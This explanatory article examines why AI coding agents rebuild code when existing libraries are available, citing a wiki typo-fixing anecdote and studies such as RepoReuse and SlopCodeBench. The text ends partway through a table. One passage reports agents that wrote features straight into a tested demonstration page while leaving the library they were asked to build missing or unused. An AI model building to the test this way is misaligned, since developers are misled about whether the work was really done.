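# Why AI coding agents often skip the search for existing code, and how incentives and metrics shape this

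## What does checking for existing code involve, and where can an agent skip it?

Programmers usually write only the part of a program that is specific to their problem and use published code for common tasks such as reading dates, encrypting passwords and drawing charts. In *Software Reuse* (1992), Krueger dated the idea of building software from existing software to 1968 and reported that it had still not become standard practice. Free online catalogues of code have since made it routine, and someone who needs to read a spreadsheet will usually look for an existing tool before writing one.

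AI coding agents often skip prior-art research, which means finding out before writing code whether a library, tool or function already does the job. The phrase comes from patent practice. A coding agent, which developers also call an "AI coding assistant", is a language model with tools that let it read files, run commands and write code in repeated steps.

A developer using Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the AI company Anthropic, wanted to fix typos on Fandom, a site where fans write encyclopedias about games and television series. According to firef1y1203, in *Claude rewrites 3,000 lines of Python instead of importing existing libraries*, by the end of the day Claude had written about 3,000 lines that duplicated three publicly available resources: pywikibot, which edits wikis by program; mwparserfromhell, which parses the markup behind a wiki page; and RETF, a set of typo-correcting rules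 that Wikipedia's editors maintain. Claude's versions included a 122-line routine for stripping out markup and a typo dictionary with 18 entries. These details come from a short summary with three quotations on the aggregator Feedbagel, so they are one person's complaint at second hand and don't show how often this happens. The case is still a useful example because the alternatives are public and easy to inspect.

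### Libraries, registries and dependencies

A library is published code that other programs can call instead of containing their own version. For example, the introductory page (README) of the Python library Pywikibot shows how to open a Wikipedia page, replace one piece of text with another and save the result in five lines. The library handles communication with MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia and Fandom's wikis. Programmers install it by typing `pip install pywikibot`, which downloads the code from PyPI, Python's public catalogue of libraries. Such a catalogue is called a package registry, and JavaScript's is npm.

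Once a project calls a library, that library is a dependency, which means the project relies on it and somebody has to keep it up to date. Libraries can also have dependencies of their own. Pywikibot, for example, tries to load a markup parser called wikitextparser and, if it isn't installed, tries mwparserfromhell instead.

Lulla and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, call dependencies commitments because each one brings licence terms, another opening for attackers and a maintenance burden that grows with time. So even when a library is free, programmers face a build-versus-buy decision. To "buy" is to adopt a library from a registry, and to "build" is to write bespoke code for the project that does what a library could have done. Lulla and Zhang give the example of a web server, which has to read the opening line of every request.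 The programmer can import h11, a Python library that does this, or write code that splits up the raw bytes according to the protocol's published rules.

Agents often make this choice without mentioning it. Lulla and Zhang describe an agent that installs a password library when a developer asks for a login feature, but doesn't mention the library in its reply. An agent can also write custom code without saying so, and a developer who has never heard of pywikibot will not notice that the agent didn't use it.

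### How a coding agent works

Willison, in *How coding agents work*, describes a coding agent as a harness around a language model. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness is ordinary software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which gives the model instructions and tools and carries out the actions that the model requests. Lynch (2026), in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, compares the model to a brain and the software around it to a body. (Lynch uses "agent" for the body alone. Most writers use it for the two together.)

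A coding agent works in a loop. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends it all back to the model. Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* describes this as running tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the loop into three phases that blend into one another: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Checking for existing code would mostly belong to the first phase.

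An agent's tools limit what it can look up. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two harnesses in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* The mini-SWE-agent harness gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode has separate tools for reading, searching, finding, editing and writing files. To search the web, an agent needs a web search tool or a command that fetches pages, and the harness must allow network access.

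Models read and write in tokens, units of roughly a short word, and companies charge for access to models by the token. A model can also take in only a limited number of tokens at once, a limit known as its context window. The user's request, the project's files, the output of commands and any search results all have to fit inside it. So does any context file, which is a file of standing instructions, with a name like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that the agent reads before it starts.

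An agent can also draw on what the model retained from training, called memory here. A model trained on a lot of public code can write `import pywikibot` without looking anything up. Memory is fast, but it covers nothing after the training data ends, and it can be wrong. Willison (2025) discussed models that invent nonexistent libraries, an error that confuses people because it is so unlike human errors.

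The basic loop does not force a search. A search happens only if the model requests one, either unprompted or because the user's or the harness's instructions call for it.

### Five steps, with the wiki as the example

Checking for existing code has five steps: noticing that the problem is common, searching the project, searching registries and the web, comparing the candidates, and either adopting one or writing new code.

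The model has to notice on its own that a task is ordinary, since no tool reports this. A request to fix typos on some fan wikis may not mention bots, MediaWiki or libraries. Before it can search, the agent has to restate the request in more general terms, such as "edit many MediaWiki pages by program". Lulla and Zhang deliberately leave this step to the agent in their test tasks, which state what the code must do without naming a library or hinting at whether to write new code or use an existing solution.

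Claude goes online when Lynch asks how to use Claude's own features, but in Lynch's account it never uses its working search tool when coding. This may be because a question about a named product prompts the model to look up the answer, whereas a coding task it can already complete does not prompt a search.

The search of the project comes next, because someone may have already solved the problem there. Memory helps very little unless the project is a well-known public one. The agent needs tools to list, search and open files, and some luck in choosing search terms, since a function that strips markup might have "clean" or "plain text" in its name. When Ma and colleagues built their test of reuse within projects, they kept the names of existing functions out of the task descriptions, because otherwise finding the functions would have taken only a text search. In the wiki case, Claude seems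 to have started from nothing, so this step would probably have turned up little.

The agent could have found what it needed in package registries or on the web. It can recall library names from memory, but it needs a tool to confirm that a library exists, is still maintained and does the job. A successful install is weak confirmation because, as Lulla and Zhang note, attackers publish malicious packages under names close to popular ones, expecting developers or their tools to install them.

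A single page would have been enough for the typo-fixing task. Wikipedia's *Help:Creating a bot* says that there is no need to write a bot from scratch and that a framework greatly speeds up the work, and it names Pywikibot as the most popular one. Any sensible query about editing wikis from Python should lead there or somewhere similar. Claude "didn't web search for prior art once," firef1y1203 wrote, and this is the only omission the account documents outright.

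Skipping the search also meant skipping the comparison, because no candidates had been found. Two were available, Pywikibot and mwcleric. Both are Python libraries for editing MediaWiki wikis, and both can be installed from PyPI with one command. mwcleric includes a few tools made specially for Fandom. Pywikibot is broader. Its *Scripts package* lists ready-made programs for jobs such as checking external links or replacing one template with another. It also lists a helper script for adding other wikis, which is presumably how a user would add a Fandom wiki.

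To choose between them, an agent can use a list of signs of quality that Frakes and Terry (1996) cite in a survey of ways to measure software reuse. The list is still useful, and includes at least three months' use in released systems, favourable reviews, thorough testing and, perhaps the best indicator, successful reuse by other people. An agent may recall roughly how popular a library is from its model's training, but it has to open the registry page or the code to check the library's current state. *Python MediaWiki Bot Framework*, Pywikibot's page on PyPI, has release notes going back to at least June 2018, which is enough to show that the library meets the three-month criterion.

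Documentation also reveals limits that would be hard to guess. According to its documentation, mwparserfromhell does not recognise translated names for the "File" prefix, so it treats file links that use them as ordinary links. On a French or German fan wiki, a typo-fixer that relied on it without further checks might "correct" the name of an image and break the page. An agent can learn this before adopting the library by reading the description, which takes one tool call.

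The last step is deciding whether to use the existing code. Adopting a library means installing it, learning how to call it and writing the code that connects it to the task. For the wikis, someone would still have had to choose the pages, apply the typo rules and leave quotations and deliberate misspellings alone, so the fair comparison is between 3,000 lines and a shorter script that uses two libraries.

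Building new code can also be the right choice. In jedi.be's *Building My Own Tools Instead of Reusing*, a developer explains that for small applications, getting exactly the right thing from an AI is now quicker than reading someone else's code and adapting to its author's decisions. The developer also remarks that Claude Code does not encourage reuse. Someone who knows what is available and still chooses to build has done the research. Claude's 3,000 lines might have been defensible on these grounds, but that defence would require a comparison with the existing options.

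### Never looking, not finding, not using

The finished code does not show where the process broke down. Lulla and Zhang plan to score each build-versus-buy decision as 1 if the agent imports an outside library and 0 if it writes the function from scratch. That suits their goal of learning whether instructions and settings shift the choice. But an agent could score 0 because it never looked, because it searched with the wrong words, or because it read a library's documentation and had a good reason to reject the library.

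Researchers ran into the same difficulty with human programmers. Frakes and Terry describe a model with seven ways for reuse to fail, in the order in which an engineer would meet them. The engineer makes no attempt to reuse; or the part does not exist, is not available, is not found, is not understood, is not valid or cannot be integrated. For coding agents it is enough to keep three failures apart:

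- **Never looking.** The agent runs no search and mentions no candidate. This is "no attempt" on the older list.
- **Looking and not finding.** The agent searches, but the relevant code does not turn up.
- **Finding but not using.** The library or function appears in front of the agent, which writes its own version anyway, perhaps because it misread the code or could not get it to run, perhaps for no visible reason.

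If no suitable library exists, or the agent has no means of obtaining it, building is simply correct.

A better search engine can help an agent whose searches come back empty, but not one that never searches. Frakes and Terry attribute "no attempt" to causes such as limited resources, lack of education and the absence of any incentive to reuse, which better search doesn't address.

Telling the failures apart requires a record of the agent's actions. Ma and colleagues keep one for code inside a project. They count a function as read if the agent opened at least one line of its body; listing the folder does not count. If the agent read the function but did not call it, they call this an execution-side gap, which corresponds to finding but not using. If it did neither, they call it an exploration-side gap. This second category includes both agents that never looked and agents that looked in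 the wrong place, and separating them requires the search commands as well.

Public libraries are also hard to classify because the model may remember them from training. Pywikibot is old and popular, so its name very probably appeared many times in Opus 4.7's training data. No one can tell from outside whether the model in some sense "found" the library and passed it over. A workable rule is to count a library as found only when its name or code appears in the session record, either in the model's own text or in a tool's output. By that rule, and taking the developer's word that no web search took place, Claude never looked for an existing library in the wiki case. A full log could still change that conclusion if it showed Claude naming pywikibot early in the day and then writing a replacement for it.

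## How often do coding agents rebuild what public libraries already provide?

Lulla and Zhang have registered a plan to measure this directly, by giving agents tasks that public libraries already solve and recording how often they write their own code instead. Claude Code and Codex will each build five programs, including a web server and a message broker, in both Python and JavaScript. Each program has five stages, and every stage contains at least one point where a well-known library on PyPI or npm would suffice. Lulla and Zhang wrote the plan before collecting any data, so for now the available evidence is less direct.

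### Libraries in agents' pull requests

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can merge or turn down. Five coding agents (Claude Code, Cursor, Devin, Copilot and Codex) submitted them to 1,832 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and work on code. Each project had more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, so the sample mostly excludes homework and abandoned experiments.

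Twist and Zhang searched the lines added in each pull request for import statements, which name the libraries a file uses, and for new entries in the manifest, the file that lists a project's dependencies. Agents imported at least one library in 29.5% of the 26,760 pull requests and added a new dependency in 345 of them (1.3%).

| Language | Pull requests | Import any library | Import an external library | Add a new dependency |
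|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 7,480 | 40.0% | 38.1% | 0.1% |
| Python | 7,190 | 37.8% | 26.6% | 2.8% |
| Go | 10,107 | 12.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| C# | 1,983 | 45.5% | 37.2% | 6.1% |
| All four | 26,760 | 29.5% | 21.8% | 1.3% |

"Any library" includes a language's standard library, the code that comes with the language. Twist and Zhang suggest that Go's low figures may be due to its strong standard library and a custom among Go programmers of avoiding outside code. Go also supplied 38% of the pull requests, so it lowers the totals. In the other three languages combined, agents imported a library in about 40% of pull requests and added a dependency in about 2%.

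Agents imported an external library in 5,823 pull requests, about 17 times as many as added a dependency, so most of those imports must be of libraries the project already had. React, a library for building web pages, was the most common import in TypeScript. An agent that imports React in a new file of a React project isn't deciding whether to build or adopt, because somebody made that decision earlier. The 29.5% is therefore weak evidence about prior-art research, and the 1.3% is better evidence.

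The 1.3% probably overstates how often an agent stops in the middle of an existing project to bring in one useful library. The 345 pull requests added 2,128 dependencies, about six each, and Twist and Zhang trace much of the variety to a few that created whole new projects, which need many libraries at once. But the count may also have missed some pull requests. Twist and Zhang's software matched text patterns in fragments of files, and although they checked 100 sets of changes per language by hand, it found surprisingly few in TypeScript, only nine out of 7,480.

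It is harder to say whether agents add too few libraries. Twist and Zhang note that there is no established baseline for how often code should import libraries, so the import rates could reflect overuse, underuse or neither. They are less cautious about new dependencies, contrasting the agents with human programmers, who commonly add libraries in TypeScript and Python. But they base this contrast on earlier research into human habits and did not count human pull requests in the same projects. Most changes to a mature project, whoever writes them, fix a bug or adjust a few lines and need no new library. The agents would look ordinary if people added a dependency in 2% of their pull requests, but very reluctant if people did so in 10%.

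Twist and Zhang suggest that the figure is low because agents often have trouble installing packages and resolving conflicts between them. They cite earlier work for this and did not look for failed installations in their own data. If they are right, some agents found a suitable library and then abandoned it. Developers supervising the agents may also have told them to avoid new libraries because they expected maintainers to resist the additions. Maintainers merged 65.5% of the Python pull requests that added dependencies, against 76.1% of all Python pull requests.

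The libraries that agents did add were often for testing, and in C# the eight added most often were all testing tools. These save the agent from writing a test framework, which hardly anyone would do anyway, and they don't replace any part of the program itself. In Python, by contrast, libraries for web requests and data analysis were near the top. Twist and Zhang leave the question of whether agents "quietly reimplement functionality" to later research.

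### What Claude Code picks when it has a free choice

Pull requests show what agents did in projects that already had their main libraries. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) instead gave Claude Code four new projects (a task manager, a data-processing service, an invoicing app and a command-line tool) and asked it for features that each lacked. The requests covered 20 categories, such as databases, payments and logins, with five wordings for each. Typical prompts were "add user authentication" and "i need a database, what should i use", and none named a tool.

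Not every category suited every project, which left 270 combinations of prompt and project. Ong and Vikati ran each combination three times on each of three Anthropic models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6), for a total of 2,430 responses, and restored the project to its original state between prompts. Another instance of Claude Code then read each response and recorded the main tool, or "Custom/DIY" if Claude had written its own solution. It could identify a main choice in 2,073 responses. In many of the others, Claude had asked a question or requested permission to proceed.

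Secondary accounts of Ong and Vikati's result disagree. Lulla and Zhang report that the models built custom solutions in 12% of cases, while ChatBotKit's *Why AI Agents Build Instead of Buy* says that Claude Code picked no tool at all in 12 of the 20 categories. ChatBotKit's version is a misreading. Claude chose custom code in 252 of the 2,073 identifiable responses (12%), and those responses were spread over 12 categories. In payments, one of those 12, Claude chose the payment company Stripe 64 times out of 70. Ong and Vikati made the mistake easy by writing on their own overview page that Claude Code builds "rather than recommending tools" in 12 of 20 categories.

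Custom code was the majority choice in only one category, feature flags, which are switches that turn a feature on for some users and off for others. Claude wrote its own feature-flag system in 55 of 80 responses and its own login system in 52 of 109. Ong and Vikati report that the models knew the alternatives for feature flags and often named them as second choices. When a response named an alternative but still built its own system, any failure was in not using a tool the model already knew about.

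The 12% is probably a little high, even by Ong and Vikati's own definition. They reread 50 of the 252 responses labelled custom and judged about 80% to be genuine. If that rate held for all 252, the true share would be closer to 10%.

Ong and Vikati also define "custom" differently from this section. Many of the alternatives in their study were paid online services, such as LaunchDarkly for feature flags, and an agent can decline a service without rebuilding a library. Logins in Python are the clearest example. Ong and Vikati classed every one of these responses as custom. Claude had passed over companies that run logins for other people's apps, but its code used passlib, a library for storing passwords safely, and python-jose, a library for signed login tokens. Lulla and Zhang would count using either library as buying.

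Other custom responses did rebuild what a library already provides. For web forms, Claude wrote its own form handling in 15 of 75 responses, although React Hook Form is a free library for that purpose. For these prompts, Claude therefore rebuilt libraries in fewer than 12% of cases, but the exact share can't be determined from the published totals.

Coding agents may well rebuild more in ordinary work than they did in Ong and Vikati's study. A prompt that ends in "what should i use" leads the agent to consider existing tools, while a request to fix typos on a wiki does not. The study's 20 categories also include famous products that a model can name from memory. Pywikibot has a much narrower audience, and none of the study's prompts called for a comparably specialized tool.

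### Newer models build more

Ong and Vikati publish under the name Amplifying, and a later study there repeated the prompts on two newer Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* gives custom code as a share of identifiable choices:

| Model | Custom code |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 13.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 20.5% |
| Fable 5 | 21.4% |

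In February, Ong and Vikati had reported lower figures for the three older models: 9.5%, 10.2% and 11.4%. Those are shares of all 810 responses per model, including responses with no identifiable choice. The later figures divide the same counts by identifiable choices only. Measured the same way, the rate still rises to about 21%, almost double that of Sonnet 4.5.

In February, Ong and Vikati's biggest finding was that "agents build, not buy". When Amplifying published the comparison with Fable 5, it presented the same 12% share of custom code as the sign of "a model that buys", in contrast to a new generation that builds. Both descriptions fit because nobody has established what share of custom code would be normal.

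Amplifying says newer models build more because they are able to. The prompts and projects stayed the same, so the change probably comes from the models, but the comparison can't separate greater ability from other differences in how Anthropic trained them. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, whose training data both run to January 2026, made the same build-or-buy choice on 95% of the prompts that both answered, so the rise is unlikely to be just chance variation between runs.

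The tendency also appears in an OpenAI model. Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, gave the same prompts in 12 categories to Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and to Codex with GPT-5.3. The two agents had the same favourite in seven categories, and in six of those it was custom code. In the February study, custom code was the favourite in at most three of 20 categories, a much smaller share. The two studies used different categories, so either study's headline percentage depends heavily on which features the researchers chose to ask for.

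### "Allergic to libraries"

In Snorkel AI's interview *SlopCodeBench* (January 2026), Gabriel Orlanski, a doctoral student at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who leads the benchmark of the same name, called models "allergic to libraries". Orlanski gave the example of a model that wrote its own code to read CSV files, a simple text format for tables, instead of using pandas, a popular Python library for data analysis. Orlanski estimated that this used 1% of a subscription's weekly allowance, and could not say why models do it.

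Orlanski had watched many agent runs by then, so the remark deserves some weight. But it is still an impression, and the benchmark's published scores neither confirm nor refute it.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent has to keep extending its own program. The agent starts from an empty folder and writes a program to a specification. At the next checkpoint, it receives a new specification and must extend its earlier code without any record of the earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The tool handles only Python files at first but later must support other languages, more complex searches and automatic corrections, so an agent that wrote everything around Python has a lot to rewrite.

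The specifications describe only what the program should do when someone runs it, and the agent never sees the tests. At the end of every checkpoint, Orlanski and colleagues score the program for correctness and for two kinds of poor quality:

- **Verbosity** is the share of lines that either duplicate other lines in the program or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.
- **Structural erosion** is the share of the program's complexity that sits in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. To compute it, Orlanski and colleagues multiply each function's number of paths by the square root of its length, and divide the total for the overcomplicated functions by the total for all functions.

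The March 2026 version of the benchmark had 20 problems with 93 checkpoints. Orlanski and colleagues ran 11 models on it, and the best passed 17.2% of the checkpoints. By May they had enlarged it to 36 problems with 196 checkpoints and tested 15 models. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 14.8%, and no model completed a whole problem. Because the set of problems changed, the lower top score doesn't mean that models got worse.

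It also reflects strict scoring. A program passes a checkpoint only if it passes every test, including all those from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can make it fail every later checkpoint. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints when Orlanski and colleagues left out the earlier tests, and 66.8% when they counted only the tests of core functions.

Quality declined as the programs grew. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and twice as eroded as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. Opus 4.7, the model that wrote 3,000 lines for the wiki typos, scored 48% for verbosity, and GPT-5.5 scored 32%. Telling the agents to write good code improved their initial code but did not slow the decline. In September 2026, Dex Horthy, the founder of the software company HumanLayer, presented newer SlopCodeBench data as evidence that unattended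 agents still degrade the code they work on, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy*.

None of these scores measures how often agents rebuild libraries. An agent that writes its own CSV reader neatly and without repetition does no worse on verbosity than one that imports a reader. The benchmark detects duplicates within the agent's own program, which bears on whether agents reuse code inside a project. Several problems also imitate existing tools, so some rebuilding is part of the assignment. The code-search problem, for example, was inspired by a published program called ast-grep. Someone could test Orlanski's remark directly by going through the finished programs and listing the parts that a library would have supplied.

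### Needless imports

Language models can also make the opposite mistake and use libraries they don't need. Lulla and Zhang cite a 2025 study by Twist and colleagues, *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, which tested eight models without the tools of a coding agent. The models used popular libraries such as NumPy, a Python library for calculations on large tables of numbers, when the task did not need them. Lulla and Zhang report that this happened in roughly 45% of cases. For example, a program that loads NumPy to average ten numbers takes on a large dependency for something Python's standard library does in one line.

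Writing code from memory could explain why models both overuse some libraries and rebuild what others provide. A model working from memory will tend to write what it has seen most often. NumPy appears in an enormous amount of public Python code, so the model may import it even when the task doesn't call for it. A specialised library appears rarely, so the model may not use it unless it searches. An agent that skips the search would then overuse famous libraries and underuse obscure ones. This is an inference from the two sets of findings, and nobody has tested it by comparing famous and obscure libraries on the same tasks.

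Library use also depends on the setting. A model answering a self-contained question can write an import statement without installing anything or checking that the program runs. An agent in a real project has to install the library, make it work with the others and add it to the manifest, where the change is visible. Twist and Zhang found that agents imported 3,988 different external libraries in pull requests, a far wider variety than Twist and colleagues had seen from models alone. Twist and Zhang attribute this to the agents' greater autonomy and their access to the whole project. A simpler explanation is that the 1,832 projects had already chosen a wide variety of libraries and the agents used those.

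Some cases could count as either error, depending on the alternative. Orlanski complained that a model had not used pandas to read a CSV file. But Python's standard library includes a CSV reader, so if the program only had to read the file, importing pandas might have been needless too. The agent would have done best to use code already on the machine.

An overall import rate can hide both errors because one raises the rate and the other lowers it. Suppose a library is the right choice for 40 of 100 tasks, and an agent imports a library in 30 of the tasks, which seems only slightly too few. But if ten of those imports were needless, the agent made the right choice in only 20 of the 40 tasks and wrote unnecessary code in the other 20.

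Something like this may have happened with caching, which means storing recent results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again. In the Python project, Ong and Vikati found that Sonnet 4.5 chose Redis in 93% of its responses on caching. Redis is a separate program that somebody has to install and keep running, which is a lot of work for a small new project. Opus 4.6 chose Redis in only 29% of its responses and wrote its own cache in 50%. The small Python library cachetools is an option between these two, and it stores results in the program's own memory. Sonnet 4.5 chose it in 7% of responses and Opus 4.6 in 14%.

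## Do agents use existing code when they can see it?

Researchers can check whether an agent saw the code it rebuilt by putting existing code on the agent's machine and logging what it opens. Ma and colleagues did this inside established Python projects, with a benchmark called RepoReuse. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did it with complete libraries. In both settings, agents often had the code they needed and still wrote their own version.

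### Five tasks in one project

RepoReuse consists of 75 chains of five programming tasks. Each chain uses one of five mature Python libraries, such as seaborn, which draws statistical charts. In every task the agent adds a new file with about three functions, which stays in the project for later tasks. The agent starts each task in a fresh session and can't remember the earlier ones, so from the second task on, the instructions list the functions it wrote before, describe what each one does and returns, and encourage the agent to reuse them. The agent must find the library's own functions itself.

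Ma and colleagues built each task around existing functions so that they would know what an agent could reuse. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, follow the calls between a library's internal functions, pick a few related functions and invent a task that needed them. The model also wrote a reference solution that calls those functions, and the tests use this solution's outputs as the correct answers. From the second task on, the average reference solution calls 1.9 of the library's functions and 2.4 functions from earlier tasks. The reuse rate is the share of these functions that the agent's code also calls.

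A low rate is not always a fault, because an agent may reach the right output in a different, equally good way. Ma and colleagues also do not report how human programmers would score on the same tasks. The tasks are harder than most everyday reuse, because GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to write only tasks that require reading the library's internal code. Programmers rarely need to read seaborn's internal code to make a chart.

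Four models took part: GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3. Each ran in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, which made eight combinations and 3,000 attempted tasks. The best combination, DeepSeek in OpenCode, failed to call 24.3% of the library functions in the reference solutions and 13.6% of its own earlier functions. Qwen3.7-plus missed about half of the library's functions and a third of its own. Averaged over all eight combinations, the results changed like this along a chain:

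| | First task | Fifth task |
|---|---|---|
| Library functions that the agent read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Library functions that it called | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Its own earlier functions that it called | 83.9% (second task) | 69.1% |
| Chains containing rebuilt logic | 13.8% | 50.8% |

By the fifth task, agents were opening less than half as many of the relevant library functions as before, but they called nearly as many. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agents picked up the calls from their own earlier files. This is plausible, because an agent that can see a working call to a function has less need to read the function itself. In all eight combinations, agents called a larger share of the library's functions than they had opened during the task.

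The jump in rebuilt logic also looks worse than it is. Once any task in a chain rebuilds an existing function, the chain stays in the count, so the figure can't fall. If agents had rebuilt something in 13.8% of chains at each of the five tasks, independently of earlier tasks, about 52% of chains would have contained a rebuilt function by the end. The actual figure was 50.8%. The projects did get messier, but a steady rate of duplication is enough to explain the jump.

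The third row is better evidence of a decline. In every combination, agents opened at least 98.9% of their own relevant functions (opening one line counts), and the instructions listed those functions anyway. Yet the share they called fell as the chain went on, by 10 to 13 percentage points for DeepSeek and 23 to 24 for Qwen. The growing list may explain some of the drop. At three functions per task, an agent has three earlier functions to consider in the second task and twelve in the fifth.

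Ma and colleagues describe one case from a seaborn chain. In the fourth task, DeepSeek wrote a function that splits a column of numbers into groups and subtracts each group's average. The fifth task asked for summaries of numbers adjusted in this way. The agent read its earlier function in full, then rewrote the grouping and subtraction from scratch. Its file passed all ten tests but was 262 lines long, compared with 68 for the reference solution.

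The agent may have started again from the original table because that seemed easier than calling the function. The fourth task's instructions required the function to return its results as tuples, which are fixed sequences of values, instead of as a table, so any caller would have to unpack them before doing further arithmetic. But the reference solution called the function, handled the tuples and needed only about a quarter as much code as the agent's.

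### A list of functions or the full code

The agents in these runs had a list of their earlier functions. To see how much the list mattered, Ma and colleagues ran all 75 chains under three conditions, using only Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode. The agent got no information about earlier tasks in the first condition, the usual list in the second, and the complete source code of every earlier file instead of the list in the third. The earlier files were in the project in all three conditions.

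| Information about earlier tasks | Own functions called | Chains with rebuilt logic by the fifth task | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 89.3% | 72.4% |
| List of functions | 67.8% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| Full source code | 29.2% | 94.7% | 70.2% |

The list more than doubled reuse, while the full source code did no better than no information at all. But the list came with a sentence encouraging the agent to reuse the functions, and the source code did not, so the result may not mean that agents need a short guide to what exists more than they need the code. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the list from that of the encouragement. Doing so would require testing the list without the encouragement and the source code with it.

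In all three conditions, the general instructions told the agent to find and reuse existing modules "where it makes sense". That evidently wasn't enough to get Qwen to reuse its own earlier work, even when it had the source code. How the source code was presented may also have mattered. The instructions introduced it as files submitted in earlier rounds and listed each file's size and checksum, which makes it look more like a record of past work than something to import.

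The list also led Qwen to use less of the library. With no information about its earlier work, Qwen opened 27.7 files per task and called 58.9% of the relevant library functions. With the list, it opened 13.5 files and called 50.5%. It apparently settled for the functions on the list and explored less, so a list that covers only part of a project can make an agent less likely to look at the rest.

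An agent can also need information that a function's source code doesn't include. *TICoder* (2026), which presents a system for writing code inside existing projects, gives the example of a function that hides sensitive settings and has a strict and a less strict mode. A model that sees only the function may not know how to call it correctly, but other calls in the same project show how to set it up. The example doesn't show how common the problem is, but it suggests one reason an agent might read a function and then avoid it.

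### Duplicates in working projects

RepoReuse's tasks are artificial, and evidence from real projects is mixed. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared pull requests by agents and by people in one open-source Python project, crewAI. Using a model that represents the meaning of code as numbers, they scored each pull request by the closest match between any function it added and any function already in the project. An identical pair would score 1. Agents averaged 0.287, which was 1.87 times the average of 0.153 for people.

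The score depends on a single closest match, so the ratio doesn't mean that agents duplicated 1.87 times as much code. A pull request that adds more functions has more chances to produce a close match, so part of the gap could come from agents adding more functions. Huang and colleagues limited this analysis to 617 pull requests in one project because it needed a lot of computation, and they note that the result might not generalise.

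By contrast, *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) reports that duplicates made up 14.29% of lines in AI-generated files, compared with 27.57% in files written by people. Most of the difference came from code repeated across files.

Both results can be true if people and models duplicate code in different ways. A programmer in a hurry copies a block into another file, and a count of duplicated lines easily catches this. Huang and colleagues argue that a model tends to rewrite the same logic with different names and layout. A line count would miss much of that duplication. DeepSeek's second version of its seaborn function, for example, would probably pass as original code. Agents may therefore copy less than people do and rewrite more, though nobody has applied both measures to the same projects.

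In November 2026, the vendor DesignVerse, a startup in Bucharest, reported testing two widely used coding agents on companies' private code. The 15 codebases came from industries such as banking, aviation and defence, and each was 15 to 20 years old with more than a million lines. The agents had access to all of the code and used the company's own components 55% to 59% of the time, according to *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code* (Constantin, 2026). DesignVerse's own system, which fetches relevant code and company documents before each call to the model, used them 92% of the time.

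The 92% figure is close to an advertisement. DesignVerse's system ran on a different model from the other two agents, and its chief executive, Andrei Manolache, told Constantin that the test did not compare one model with and without company context. The codebases are private and the other two agents are anonymous, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The 55% to 59% is more believable because it falls within the range that RepoReuse found for library functions (49% to 76%), but the two measures differ. DesignVerse failed an agent for choosing a public library when the company had its own component. A bank may well want that rule, but an agent that imports a public library hasn't rebuilt anything.

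Agents can even fail to use a library they have just written. In *Building to the Test*, Yanuo Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, running on either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to recreate a data table for web pages as a reusable library. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could check its work with 222 tests of a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In seven of those 12 runs, it wrote features such as sorting directly into the demonstration page, and the matching library code was either missing or unused. Disabling the unused code did not change the test results. In the six runs without access to the tests, the agent wrote real but incomplete libraries.

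### Working with a complete library

The functions in RepoReuse are internal and mostly undocumented, so an agent has some reason to avoid them. A published library comes with instructions and examples. Orlanski and colleagues used a benchmark called LibraryDesignBench to test how agents work with complete libraries. First, one agent designs and writes a library from a description of what it must do. Then other agents write programs with it, and the quality of those programs determines the library's score.

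The benchmark covers 15 libraries in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Haskell, and 242 programs to write with them. Nine models, including Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, designed libraries. Three less capable models wrote the programs: GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM 5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. For comparison, they also wrote each program with no library and with what Orlanski and colleagues call the production library, an established human-written library such as pandas.

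Experts prepared a compact reference program for each problem, using the production library. A program's simplicity score measures its size and complexity relative to that reference. A program no larger or more complex than the reference scores 100, and one with double the reference's value on every measure scores 50.

| Library available | Tests passed | Simplicity | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|
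| None | 86.4% | 46.3 | $0.098 |
| Production library | 85.4% | 61.5 | $0.240 |
| Library by Opus 5.5 | 86.6% | 64.5 | $0.174 |

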